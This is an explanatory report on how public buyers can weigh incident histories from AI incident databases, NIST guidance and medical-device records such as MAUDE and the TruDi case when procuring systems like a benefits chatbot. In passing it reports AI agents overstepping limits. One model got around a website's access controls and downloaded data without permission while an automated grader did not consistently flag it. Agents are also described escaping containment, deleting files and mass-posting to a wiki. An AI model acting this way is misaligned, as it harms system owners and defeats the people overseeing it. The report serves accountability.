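# Using Incident Histories of Similar AI Systems in Public Procurement Decisions

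## What is an incident history, and where does it enter a public buyer's decision?

Public procurement is how governments and other public bodies buy goods, services and software. Cities, states and national agencies now use it to buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots that answer residents' questions, cameras that spot potholes and software that reads number plates. A public buyer rarely has much evidence of its own about such a system before the system arrives, but several public databases now make it easy to look up what went wrong with comparable systems elsewhere. It is harder to decide whether those results can properly count for or against a new purchase, and medical device regulators have struggled with a similar question for decades.

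### Incidents, histories and exposure

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, came close to causing it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a nonprofit, also includes near harm. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts a near harm when the system started a chain of events that could readily have done damage and something outside the system stopped it. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but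 one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. A buyer has reason to prefer the broader definition, because an error in a benefits payment points to the same fault in the system whether or not a caseworker catches it in time.

Two more of their rules affect incident counts. An event belongs in the database only if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually a product error, not an incident, unless some concrete harm follows.

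An incident history is the set of recorded incidents of one system, or of a group of systems, over a period. A comparator is an existing system whose incident history a buyer uses to judge a proposed one. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, measured in conversations for a chatbot, scans for an imaging tool, or miles for a car. For example, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, deaths in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970 after adjustment for passenger miles. A raw count of deaths would greatly understate this gain because people fly far more now. AI incident records seldom include a comparable measure of exposure.

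### A city and its chatbot

A hypothetical city is considering a chatbot to answer residents' questions about benefits, such as who qualifies for housing support or when a form is due. It expects 300,000 conversations in the first year and will accept at most 10 serious errors per million conversations. A serious error is a wrong answer that a resident relies on and that causes them to lose, or nearly lose, money or an entitlement. Every serious error is therefore also an AI incident, but a wrong answer that the resident ignores is neither.

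The tolerance works out to one serious error per 100,000 conversations, or three in the first year. That rate is very hard to check in advance. If the chatbot's true rate were exactly at the limit and errors occurred independently, a pilot of 1,000 conversations would produce 0.01 serious errors on average, so about 99 pilots in 100 would have none. Even if the chatbot's error rate were ten times the limit, about nine pilots in ten would have no serious errors. The city would therefore want the record of another chatbot that has handled millions of conversations.

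A city buying a chatbot to answer questions about housing support may find three kinds of incident history. The first covers the same product in another city. The software is mostly the same, but the benefits rules, the documents that staff loaded into it and the languages that residents speak are probably different. The second covers the supplier's other products, such as an assistant for parking permits. The city can learn from it something about how the company tests its products and how promptly it admits faults, but little about housing support. The third covers other suppliers' benefits chatbots. These may share no code with the proposed system, but they do the same task for similar residents, and their wrong answers can cause the same kinds of harm.

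A search by name finds the first two records but misses the rivals' records. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, call matching by tool or vendor name the most obvious approach and the least reliable, and recommend comparing intended uses instead. A widely used model gathers incidents from many unrelated applications, most of them irrelevant to any one buyer, while a highly relevant incident may involve a different model. The argument is strong for general-purpose models, though their post describes one company's matching method and gives no figures for how often it finds the right incidents. It is weaker for the city's case, because when a narrow product does the same job in another city, searching by name or by use finds the same records. A name search is then a sensible place to start.

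The three records can also overlap in ways a buyer cannot see. Two rival benefits chatbots may run on the same language model, so a fault in that model would belong in both histories.

### Where a history enters a purchase

Purchasing rules vary from place to place, but most public purchases go through similar stages. A department identifies a need, researches the market, checks suppliers, evaluates bids, approves the purchase, signs a contract and then monitors what it bought. It can use an incident history at any of these stages.

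While the city is still defining its need, it has no supplier, so it can use only the incident records of benefits chatbots in general. These can still be useful at this stage. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) notes that a risk assessment can begin once a government has a use in mind, before it has chosen a system, vendor or model. The guide draws on interviews with 19 US city employees, so it shows what some cities do but not how common those practices are. One of its examples is a chatbot for 311, the number many US cities use for non-emergency services. Assessing that chatbot requires knowing which residents already have trouble reaching the government, for instance because of language barriers. Past incidents can point to other problems while requirements are easiest to add.

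During market research, the city asks suppliers and other governments what products exist. At this stage it can also learn about a product's record elsewhere, often by telephone, because a counterpart in another city may know of problems that never reached a public database. Some cities skip this work by using cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that other governments can then adopt. A city that joins accepts the state's choice of product and can ask earlier customers about it. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari warn in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) that this arrangement can also concentrate risk, because many jurisdictions end up with the same terms. Eslami and colleagues advise cities to vet such tools again for their own context and needs.

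Supplier checks establish whether a company can be trusted to perform, and buyers can consider the record of its other products at this stage. The law limits how far a buyer may hold that record against the company. It also limits bid evaluation. Evaluators generally score bids against criteria that the buyer published beforehand, so an incident history can affect a score only if the buyer included something relevant in those criteria.

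At approval, an official or committee decides whether to go ahead. In San José, California, a department submits a proposal, the city's IT divisions review it for matters such as privacy and cybersecurity, and the Chief Privacy Officer then facilitates the risk analysis. The city can use an incident history at this point in two ways. It can add a risk to its list. For example, if benefits chatbots elsewhere have misquoted deadlines, the city would test whether this one does too. It can also revise its estimate of serious errors per million conversations, which may move the estimate above or below the limit of 10. The first use needs one well-documented incident. The second needs incident counts, exposure data and a defensible claim of similarity, and it is the one that could lead the city to reject a good system or approve a bad one.

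A city can use the contract to demand information it lacked when it chose, but few governments seem to do so. Kim and Kesari analysed state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were standard boilerplate, while 5.3% addressed transparency and 2.4% fairness and accountability. Some of those contracts run for a decade or more. The Federation of American Scientists piece recommends that states make a vendor fact sheet a condition of award and renewal. Buyers could use that fact sheet to ask about past incidents.

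Once the chatbot is running, it builds its own incident history, and for this history the city knows the exposure because it can count the conversations. Incidents also continue elsewhere, which is why Kornilova and colleagues favour continuous matching over a single review. Suppliers also add AI features to products that a government already owns, so the system in use in the third year may differ from the one the city approved. Eslami and colleagues suggest contract terms that require vendors to disclose such additions. None of these stages covers free tools that employees start using without telling anyone, or software donated to a police department.

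### What NIST's framework says about past incidents

The best-known official text linking incident histories to such decisions is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build, use or acquire AI, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under MAP 5.1, an item in the map function of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation identifies and documents the likelihood and magnitude of each possible impact, good or bad. It can base the estimate on public incident reports, "past uses of AI systems in similar contexts", its expected use of the system, comments from people outside the team that built or deployed it, or other data.

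The item clearly allows a buyer to look at incident histories but gives almost no help in using them. Because of the "or", a city that never opened an incident database could satisfy it with outside feedback alone. It has no rule for deciding which contexts are similar and no method for turning reports into a likelihood. The item covers both magnitude and likelihood, and incident reports are more useful for the first. One account of a family that lost its rent support after a chatbot's mistake is good evidence of how serious the harm can be, but close to worthless as evidence of how likely it is.

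The city can use the estimate in two neighbouring parts of the framework. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance, which for the city is the limit of 10 per million. After completing the map function, it should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. NIST puts most testing later, under the measure function, where the organisation demonstrates the system's performance in conditions similar to the deployment setting. A city that followed this order strictly would base its first decision on histories and expectations, before it had test results. NIST says the functions need not run in a fixed order, so a careful buyer would do some testing before that decision.

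The wording above comes from version 1.0, which NIST is now revising, so a solicitation that cites MAP 5.1 should name the version. The companion Playbook, a set of voluntary suggestions for each item, will change after the framework does, according to a notice on NIST's *Map* page.

### The case for using histories, and the doubt

The argument for using incident histories is that harms that have already happened are foreseeable, and a public body has a poor excuse for repeating a harm it could have found with an hour's search. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which announced the launch of the AI Incident Database, says that "Avoiding repeated AI failures requires making past failures known." In one of its examples, a risk officer works at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches for past incidents and finds a case in which a system translated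 a user's "good morning" as "attack them" and police arrested him. The officer cannot make such mistranslations impossible, but can have the product label its output as machine translation. The officer can decide to do this without knowing how often such errors occur.

Incident counts are hard to compare. A product may show more incidents than its rival because it is worse, because ten times as many people use it, or because journalists looked into it. Kornilova and colleagues also state that the absence of a matching incident is not evidence that there is no risk. Even records that companies must file by law can mislead. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in the medical journal *The BMJ* of reports that bundle several device problems together. In 11% of these summary reports, the manufacturer had wrongly entered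 a single event, and that mistake alone hid nearly 12,000 events from the count.

### The precedent in medical devices

Medical devices are a closer comparison for a public buyer of AI than aviation or computer security, the fields that designers of AI incident reporting tend to look to. The AI Incident Database drew on both fields, and slides that Carnegie Mellon University (2026) presented at a NIST workshop again offer them as models. But airlines know their passenger miles, so they can compare incidents with the amount of use. A software vulnerability exists in the code whether or not anyone exploits it, whereas Kornilova and colleagues observe that a non-security AI harm arises only when the system is put to a use it cannot reliably handle. With medical devices, competing companies sell similar products, hospitals use them in different ways on different patients, and reports of harm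 accumulate without a count of use. The regulator lets most new devices onto the market because they resemble old ones. The comparison is imperfect because a supplier can change a chatbot overnight, while a hip implant does not change after surgery.

MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public collection of reports about device problems. Reporting is mandatory for manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes, and voluntary for doctors and patients. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if it recurred, either in the same device or in a similar one that the manufacturer sells. According to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the agency receives several hundred thousand reports of suspected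 deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions each year. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the reports are not intended for evaluating rates or comparing devices, because many events go unreported and the reports don't include how often a device is used. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and scheduled it to replace MAUDE that May.

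510(k) clearance is the US route to market for a device whose maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the new device must have the same intended use as the old one. If its technological characteristics differ, they must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. That data can come from laboratory tests, software validation or clinical studies. The FDA usually decides within 90 days and does not typically inspect the factory first. Some devices cannot use this route and need premarket approval, a separate application.

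The predicate is the older device in that comparison. It serves roughly the same purpose as the city's comparator, except that the manufacturer picks it. Under the FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*, a company may choose any legally marketed device, including one that has since left the market, though companies usually choose recently cleared devices. It must name a primary predicate, the one most similar in its indications for use and its technology. It may add others, but it may not use a "split predicate", which means matching the intended use of one device and the technology of another. A buyer could adopt the same rule for comparators, because a city that relies on one chatbot for reassurance about benefits questions and another for reassurance about the software has no evidence from a system that combined the two.

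A recall is a correction or removal of a device that breaks a law the FDA enforces. Despite the name, a recall can consist of new labels, a repair or a change of settings, and patients often keep the device. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* describes three classes: Class I, for a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death; Class II, for temporary or reversible problems or a slight chance of serious ones; and Class III, for products unlikely to cause any health problem. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves, and the FDA then assesses the hazard, assigns the class and posts the action in a public database. A recall is firmer evidence than a report because both the company and the regulator have examined the fault. A supplier that changes a benefits chatbot's software after a bad answer makes much the same kind of correction, but no agency grades the change or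 lists it where the next city could find it.

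## What do incident records contain, and what never reaches them?

No agency keeps a list of corrected chatbots, so a buyer who wants to know what went wrong elsewhere depends mainly on collections of press coverage. Volunteers, editors and language models compile these collections, and their definitions of a single incident differ.

### Collections built from the news

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles. Editors check each submission and group reports of the same event under one incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database by the middle of 2026, drawn from 5,866 submissions. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the incidents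 recorded by May 2024, and that most of the leading sources were American or European news outlets. A failure covered only by a local paper in a language other than English is unlikely to be recorded.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes voluntary submissions and reviews them before publication. In May 2024 it held 905 entries and the AIID held 657. Its scope is wider because it accepts controversies as well as harms. One entry concerns Adobe's use of competitors' images to train its image generator. Agarwal and Nene found that the two databases share only six data fields. AIAAIC has a field for the sector, which a public buyer would want to filter by, and the AIID had none. The AIID has a field for who suffered the harm, while AIAAIC reserves its harm data for premium members.

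In the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a news platform automatically groups articles into clusters, and a language model sorts each cluster into incident, hazard or neither. This produces a much larger record, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by the middle of 2026, but the number of entries is a less reliable count of events. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about one event published further apart can become separate entries. Later coverage, such as reports of lawsuits and retrospectives, often appears months after an event.

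Individual entries vary just as much in what they cover. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers multiple developers' losses in one entry. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) combines breaches at several companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), added two weeks later, is about a company reorganisation but mentions the Hugging Face breach as background. Anyone searching for that breach could find both entries and count it twice.

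The AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to sort AIID entries by type of risk and severity of harm. It is a convenient index, but it contains no incidents of its own, so adding its totals to the AIID's would count the same incidents twice.

Mengesha and colleagues show how far duplication can distort a trend. They searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID gave 12 matches for 2025, which represented an estimated 10,000 to 110,000 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two entries that described whole populations of users or chatbots.

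Human editors face the same difficulty. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. The AIID treats the scandal as one incident, but an editor could also justify one entry per family, which would add thousands to the total. Chatbots raise the problem daily, because a small error rate across millions of users produces more wrong answers than any editor could log.

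The most careful combined total comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which screens and merges records from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor as of early September 2026. It counts 9,001 incidents since the start of 2016, of which 2,872 come from the AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 appear only in the OECD monitor. The total is smaller than the monitor's own from some months earlier because many of the monitor's entries involved no actual harm or repeated an event already on file.

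### What developers publish about themselves

Since September 2026, buyers have also been able to read one developer's reports on its own models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* commits OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to publishing cases of misalignment, in which a model ignores instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. OpenAI released six reports with the framework. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), the company's disclosure page listed 19 cases by October 16.

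*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually those involving outsiders, take longer. These deadlines don't address slow detection. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Press reports also leave the date of the earliest case unclear. Forlini puts it in January, while Fried and Sabin mention file uploads from the previous October.

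These reports give more detail than a news summary, and several quote the model's chain of thought, the text in which it writes out its reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need this material, along with activity logs and details of the system's tools, to work out why an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) caused harm. Public databases rarely hold any of it. Many of OpenAI's cases arose in training or testing, which limits their use to the hypothetical city choosing a benefits chatbot. They offer clues about the model a product might be built on, but none about how often that product misquotes a deadline.

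Few AI developers publish accounts of their systems' incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a 2026 collection, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI post. Companies shared only two more, anonymously. A buyer who ranked suppliers by these numbers would penalise Anthropic and OpenAI for publishing their incidents.

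Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what to report. In early September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. OpenAI said it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for such reports, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

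### What the law requires, and who sees it

European regulators did receive a report on the wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission confirmed this but would not say when the report had arrived. The public learned of the episode from the researchers. Such secrecy is the normal result of the reporting laws now in place:

| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | Applies from |
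|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, and sometimes the organisations using them | National authorities | August 2026 in the original timetable |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
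| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State government | January 2027 |

A buyer has no right under any of these laws to read the reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the two kinds of EU report go to different parts of the system, and that no one has a mandate to combine or publish them. Fortune reports that the deadline for reporting incidents with general-purpose models is 15 days, or two days for the most serious ones. The start date of the rules for high-risk systems needs checking before anyone relies on it, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions.

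The laws also cover few of the products that cities buy. The two American laws apply to a handful of developers and deal with catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. In the EU, the high-risk category includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, but a chatbot that only answers questions may fall outside it. Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. As of May 2026, they found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

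### One incident, six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as its cause, and a record must survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, a database must pick up the report, and the event must fit that database's definition of an incident.

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was working on a research task when a government statistics website blocked its request. The model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission.

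The case almost went undetected. An automated grader, another AI model that scored the work, did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem, and OpenAI discovered it only months later. OpenAI could attribute the incident to its model because it had stored the model's chain of thought, in which the model repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical. If the website's staff had noticed the download, they would probably have attributed it to an ordinary intruder. The stored text also allowed the case to be recorded. Disclosure depended on OpenAI's new policy, and the company published the case in October without naming the website. Fortune then covered it, which gave the AIID's contributors and the OECD's software an article to find.

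Even a case with this much evidence may not pass the last filter, scope. Data on hospital beds probably describes hospitals rather than patients, so it is hard to identify anyone the download harmed. An editor could log the case as an incident because the model broke into a system, classify it as a hazard, or leave it out.

The harm the city fears most is much less likely to be recorded. Suppose a chatbot gives a resident the wrong deadline and she loses two months of housing support. She may never learn that the answer was wrong. If she complains, the caseworker's file will show a late application, with no mention of a chatbot. The supplier may have deleted the conversation by then, and neither the supplier nor the city gains by telling a journalist. Her loss fits every database's definition of an incident, but none of them will record it.

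The pass rates of the filters multiply, so modest differences at each one become large differences at the end. If a kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter it reaches, 53% of cases get through all six. At 50% per filter, only 1.6% do. The reporting fraction is the share of real incidents that ends up in a given record, and in this example it differs between the two kinds of harm by a factor of 34. A database could then hold equal numbers of both even though one was 34 times as common. These pass rates are invented, and nobody has measured real ones for benefits chatbots.

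Mengesha and colleagues describe which kinds of harm tend to enter incident databases. A chatbot's shocking answer that spreads online and draws a company statement has a high chance of being recorded, as does a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Bias cases that reach court have a moderate chance. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country has the lowest chance. Each person loses a little, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

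Slow harms are also less likely to be recorded, because the databases define an incident as an event. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC and warn that harms that accumulate without a single trigger rarely appear there. They excluded the OECD monitor because software curates it and it uses a broader definition. In their sample, most incidents arose from the way people used a system, often maliciously, and hurt someone other than the user. In a benefits chatbot's typical serious error, by contrast, the system makes the mistake and the user is harmed.

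### Mandatory reports on AI medical devices

A legal duty to report should help with disclosure and capture, the filters where AI records depend most on goodwill. The FDA's MAUDE database, which includes mandatory reports from manufacturers, can be used to check this. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 823 FDA-cleared AI devices and the 943 reports linked to them from 2010 to 2023.

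Babic and colleagues found that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by device type, where the top four types account for only 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. On either figure the reports are heavily concentrated, and two products dominate, a system that identifies microbes in patient samples and a glucose meter that works with a phone app. If 98% is right, at least 800 of the 823 devices had no reports. That could mean they worked, hardly anyone used them, or nobody recognised their errors. Babic and colleagues decline to call the two products unsafe, partly because their makers may be more diligent about filing reports.

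Many reports lack basic facts, and the gaps are wider for AI devices than for others:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts printed beside it come to about 65%, but 65% is still far above 43%. For a buyer, location is the most important missing detail. An AI tool that works well in one hospital can fail in another with different patients, and nobody can look for that pattern in reports that omit the location. Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to fill the gaps. In one report, the glucose meter's maker noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

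Event labels can also mislead. Two of the 943 reports are labeled as deaths, both involving users of the glucose meter. In one case, a woman called to report her husband's death, and according to the company's report, it later became clear that the device was not involved. In the other, the user had many health complications and nothing indicated that the meter was involved. Under the FDA's rules, neither report should be labeled as a death. A buyer looking only at event types would see two deaths for one product and none for any of its AI rivals.

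Incident records also lose information because their reporting categories were designed for hardware. About 91% of the AI reports describe a malfunction, compared with 77% for other devices. But an AI tool can do harm while working exactly as built, for instance because the patient population has changed since its training or because it performs worse for one racial group. Babic and colleagues argue that the malfunction category cannot properly describe such problems. A nurse who sees one wrong result at a time would also have little chance of spotting them, and the law can compel a manufacturer to report only problems that somebody has noticed.

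### What suppliers tell their investors

Buyers might look to suppliers' own statements to fill these gaps. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they face liability for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with these filings, using 24 types of risk. They matched 1,901 incidents to a company that had filed both before and after the incident.

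In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies reported the incident itself in fewer than 2% of cases. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks companies face but omit much of the harm to other people.

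Coverage is improving. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a general sentence is enough to count as a match. Microsoft's 2018 filing, for example, warns that "AI algorithms may be flawed." That is true of every supplier, so it cannot help a city choose between them.

Most of a city's AI suppliers may not appear in SEC filings. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company. OpenAI, which was private, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Companies that supplied the system had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for companies that only used it. A listed contractor that builds a benefits chatbot on another company's model could therefore have a poor incident record without having disclosed the risk in its annual report.

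### What a biased record can still show

The usual reply is that incidents can be informative without being representative. Li and colleagues accept that their 499 cases probably misrepresent how common each harm is, but still use them to map what can go wrong and who suffers. One confirmed case proves that a failure is possible, however many filters it passed through before it was recorded. Mengesha and colleagues also treat the databases as a reasonable lower bound on most kinds of harm, because underreporting outweighs double counting.

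The reply is sound if the buyer reads more than the headline and the label. The two deaths linked to the glucose meter prove nothing about the meter, and the 77 chatbot entries contained three cases. A lower bound based on such labels could therefore be too high. Reading the underlying articles for ten minutes removes most of this risk when a search returns a dozen entries, but not when it returns thousands.

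Bias also affects which risks a buyer notices. If the city based its list of risks on the 499 generative AI incidents alone, impersonation and deliberate misuse would rank near the top. Wrong answers that cost residents money would rank much lower, and a slow decline in the quality of answers for one language group might not appear at all. The city would have to add those risks from its own knowledge of who already struggles to claim benefits.

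A single entry can show a buyer which harms to ask about, even if it can't be used to work out a rate. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Dutch childcare scandal has no clear start or end date and combines thousands of families into one incident, but it documents that an algorithm used in a benefits system contributed to false accusations of fraud, heavy debts and the removal of children into foster care. A city that reads it before buying a chatbot has good reason to ask whether anyone could use the chatbot's conversations to look for fraud.

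## What can a count of incidents say without a denominator?

Comparing two products takes a rate, not a single documented case. Mengesha and colleagues list at least three things that a raw count mixes together: how much people use a system, how often it harms them when they do, and how likely anyone is to record the harm. The count is the product of the three:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting fraction

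Suppose two benefits chatbots each have six serious errors on record.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Serious errors per million conversations | 10 | 1,000 |
| Serious errors that happened | 60 | 600 |
| Share of errors on record | 10% | 1% |
| Recorded errors | 6 | 6 |

Chatbot A makes 10 serious errors per million conversations, which is exactly the hypothetical city's limit, and chatbot B makes 1,000. Both have the same number of recorded errors, because A is used ten times as much and each of its errors is ten times as likely to be recorded. These figures are invented, but a popular product from a famous company probably does get both more use and more scrutiny, and each raises its incident count.

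If the city knows how many conversations each chatbot has had, it can divide the six recorded errors for each by that number. This gives one recorded error per million conversations for A and ten for B. These rates rank the chatbots correctly but still understate the gap between them tenfold.

A buyer can compare a product's incident counts from different years if the same share of incidents goes unrecorded each year. Dividing one year's count by another's then cancels that share out, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than absolute numbers. But the share can change suddenly. According to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*, Philips filed 30 reports between 2011 and April 2021 that it linked to crumbling foam in its breathing machines, none involving an injury or a death. In April 2021 the company told the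 agency that it planned to act on the foam, and the FDA has since received more than 116,000 reports, including 561 of deaths. Foam may well decay with age, but that cannot explain an increase of several thousandfold. More likely, patients and doctors now knew what to look for.

### TruDi before and after AI

The same difficulty affects the best-known recent claim that adding AI made a medical device more dangerous. TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Johnson & Johnson (2018) announced its US launch after surgeons completed the first cases at two facilities that April. In 2021 Acclarent, the subsidiary that sold TruDi, added machine-learning software that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

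*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, compares the reports the FDA received before and after that change. In about three years without AI, the agency received eight reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Between the change and November 2025, it received at least 100, and at least 10 people were injured. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

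Eight reports in three to three and a half years is 2.3 to 2.7 a year. A hundred in about four years is roughly 24 a year, or nine to eleven times as many. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain an increase that large. Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, and one suit alleges that the product was arguably safer before the AI was added. That is a claim about the harm rate, but the number of reports depends on all three factors. The FDA's warning against inferring rates from device reports also applies to changes over time.

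Greater use of TruDi could account for much of the rise in reports. If surgeons performed nine to eleven times as many TruDi operations a year after 2021 as before, the number of reports per operation did not change. That much growth is believable for a product that started at two facilities. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists 141 affected units across 29 states and the District of Columbia, and it covers only certain software versions. But a unit may be used every day or not at all, and no public source gives the number of operations.

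The reporting fraction may have risen too. The 2023 recall letter asked hospitals to phone in any adverse reactions or quality problems, and a lawsuit can bring an old operation to a manufacturer's attention. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one event. Reuters' story can't have inflated the count, since it came out afterwards, but it will affect later counts. The AI Incident Database (2026) has an entry for one of the two strokes, which followed an operation in May 2023, but editors created the entry in June 2026, four months after the press coverage. Anyone who sorts such entries by the date they were added will see a cluster of TruDi harm in 2026.

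The harm rate itself could have risen without the AI being responsible. The recall concerned a fault that showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place on the screen. The FDA attributed the fault to a software design change. The recall notice lists cerebrospinal fluid leaks and skull base damage among the possible results but doesn't mention AI.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi in operations where something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused the injuries. The first point is fair, and the identity above doesn't account for it because it assumes that every recorded incident is real. At least 16 other reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded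 that its device had missed one. Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices from the FDA's list of AI products, of which only 115, about 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming.

Integra's reply is weaker on the injuries, because most of those reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were, not just that it was present. Integra is also better placed than anyone else to estimate how many operations used the system, but the reply Reuters printed gives no figure.

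One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the suits' allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. If the accuracy claim proved true, a hospital would probably learn more about TruDi from it than from the hundred reports, because it concerns how well the software works rather than how many people complained.

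### What changes when someone knows the number of operations

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) collected 10,624 reports on surgical robots that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013. They also had the number of operations, a figure that is missing for TruDi. They relied on the manufacturer's own publications for this number, which was more than 1.7 million over the same period.

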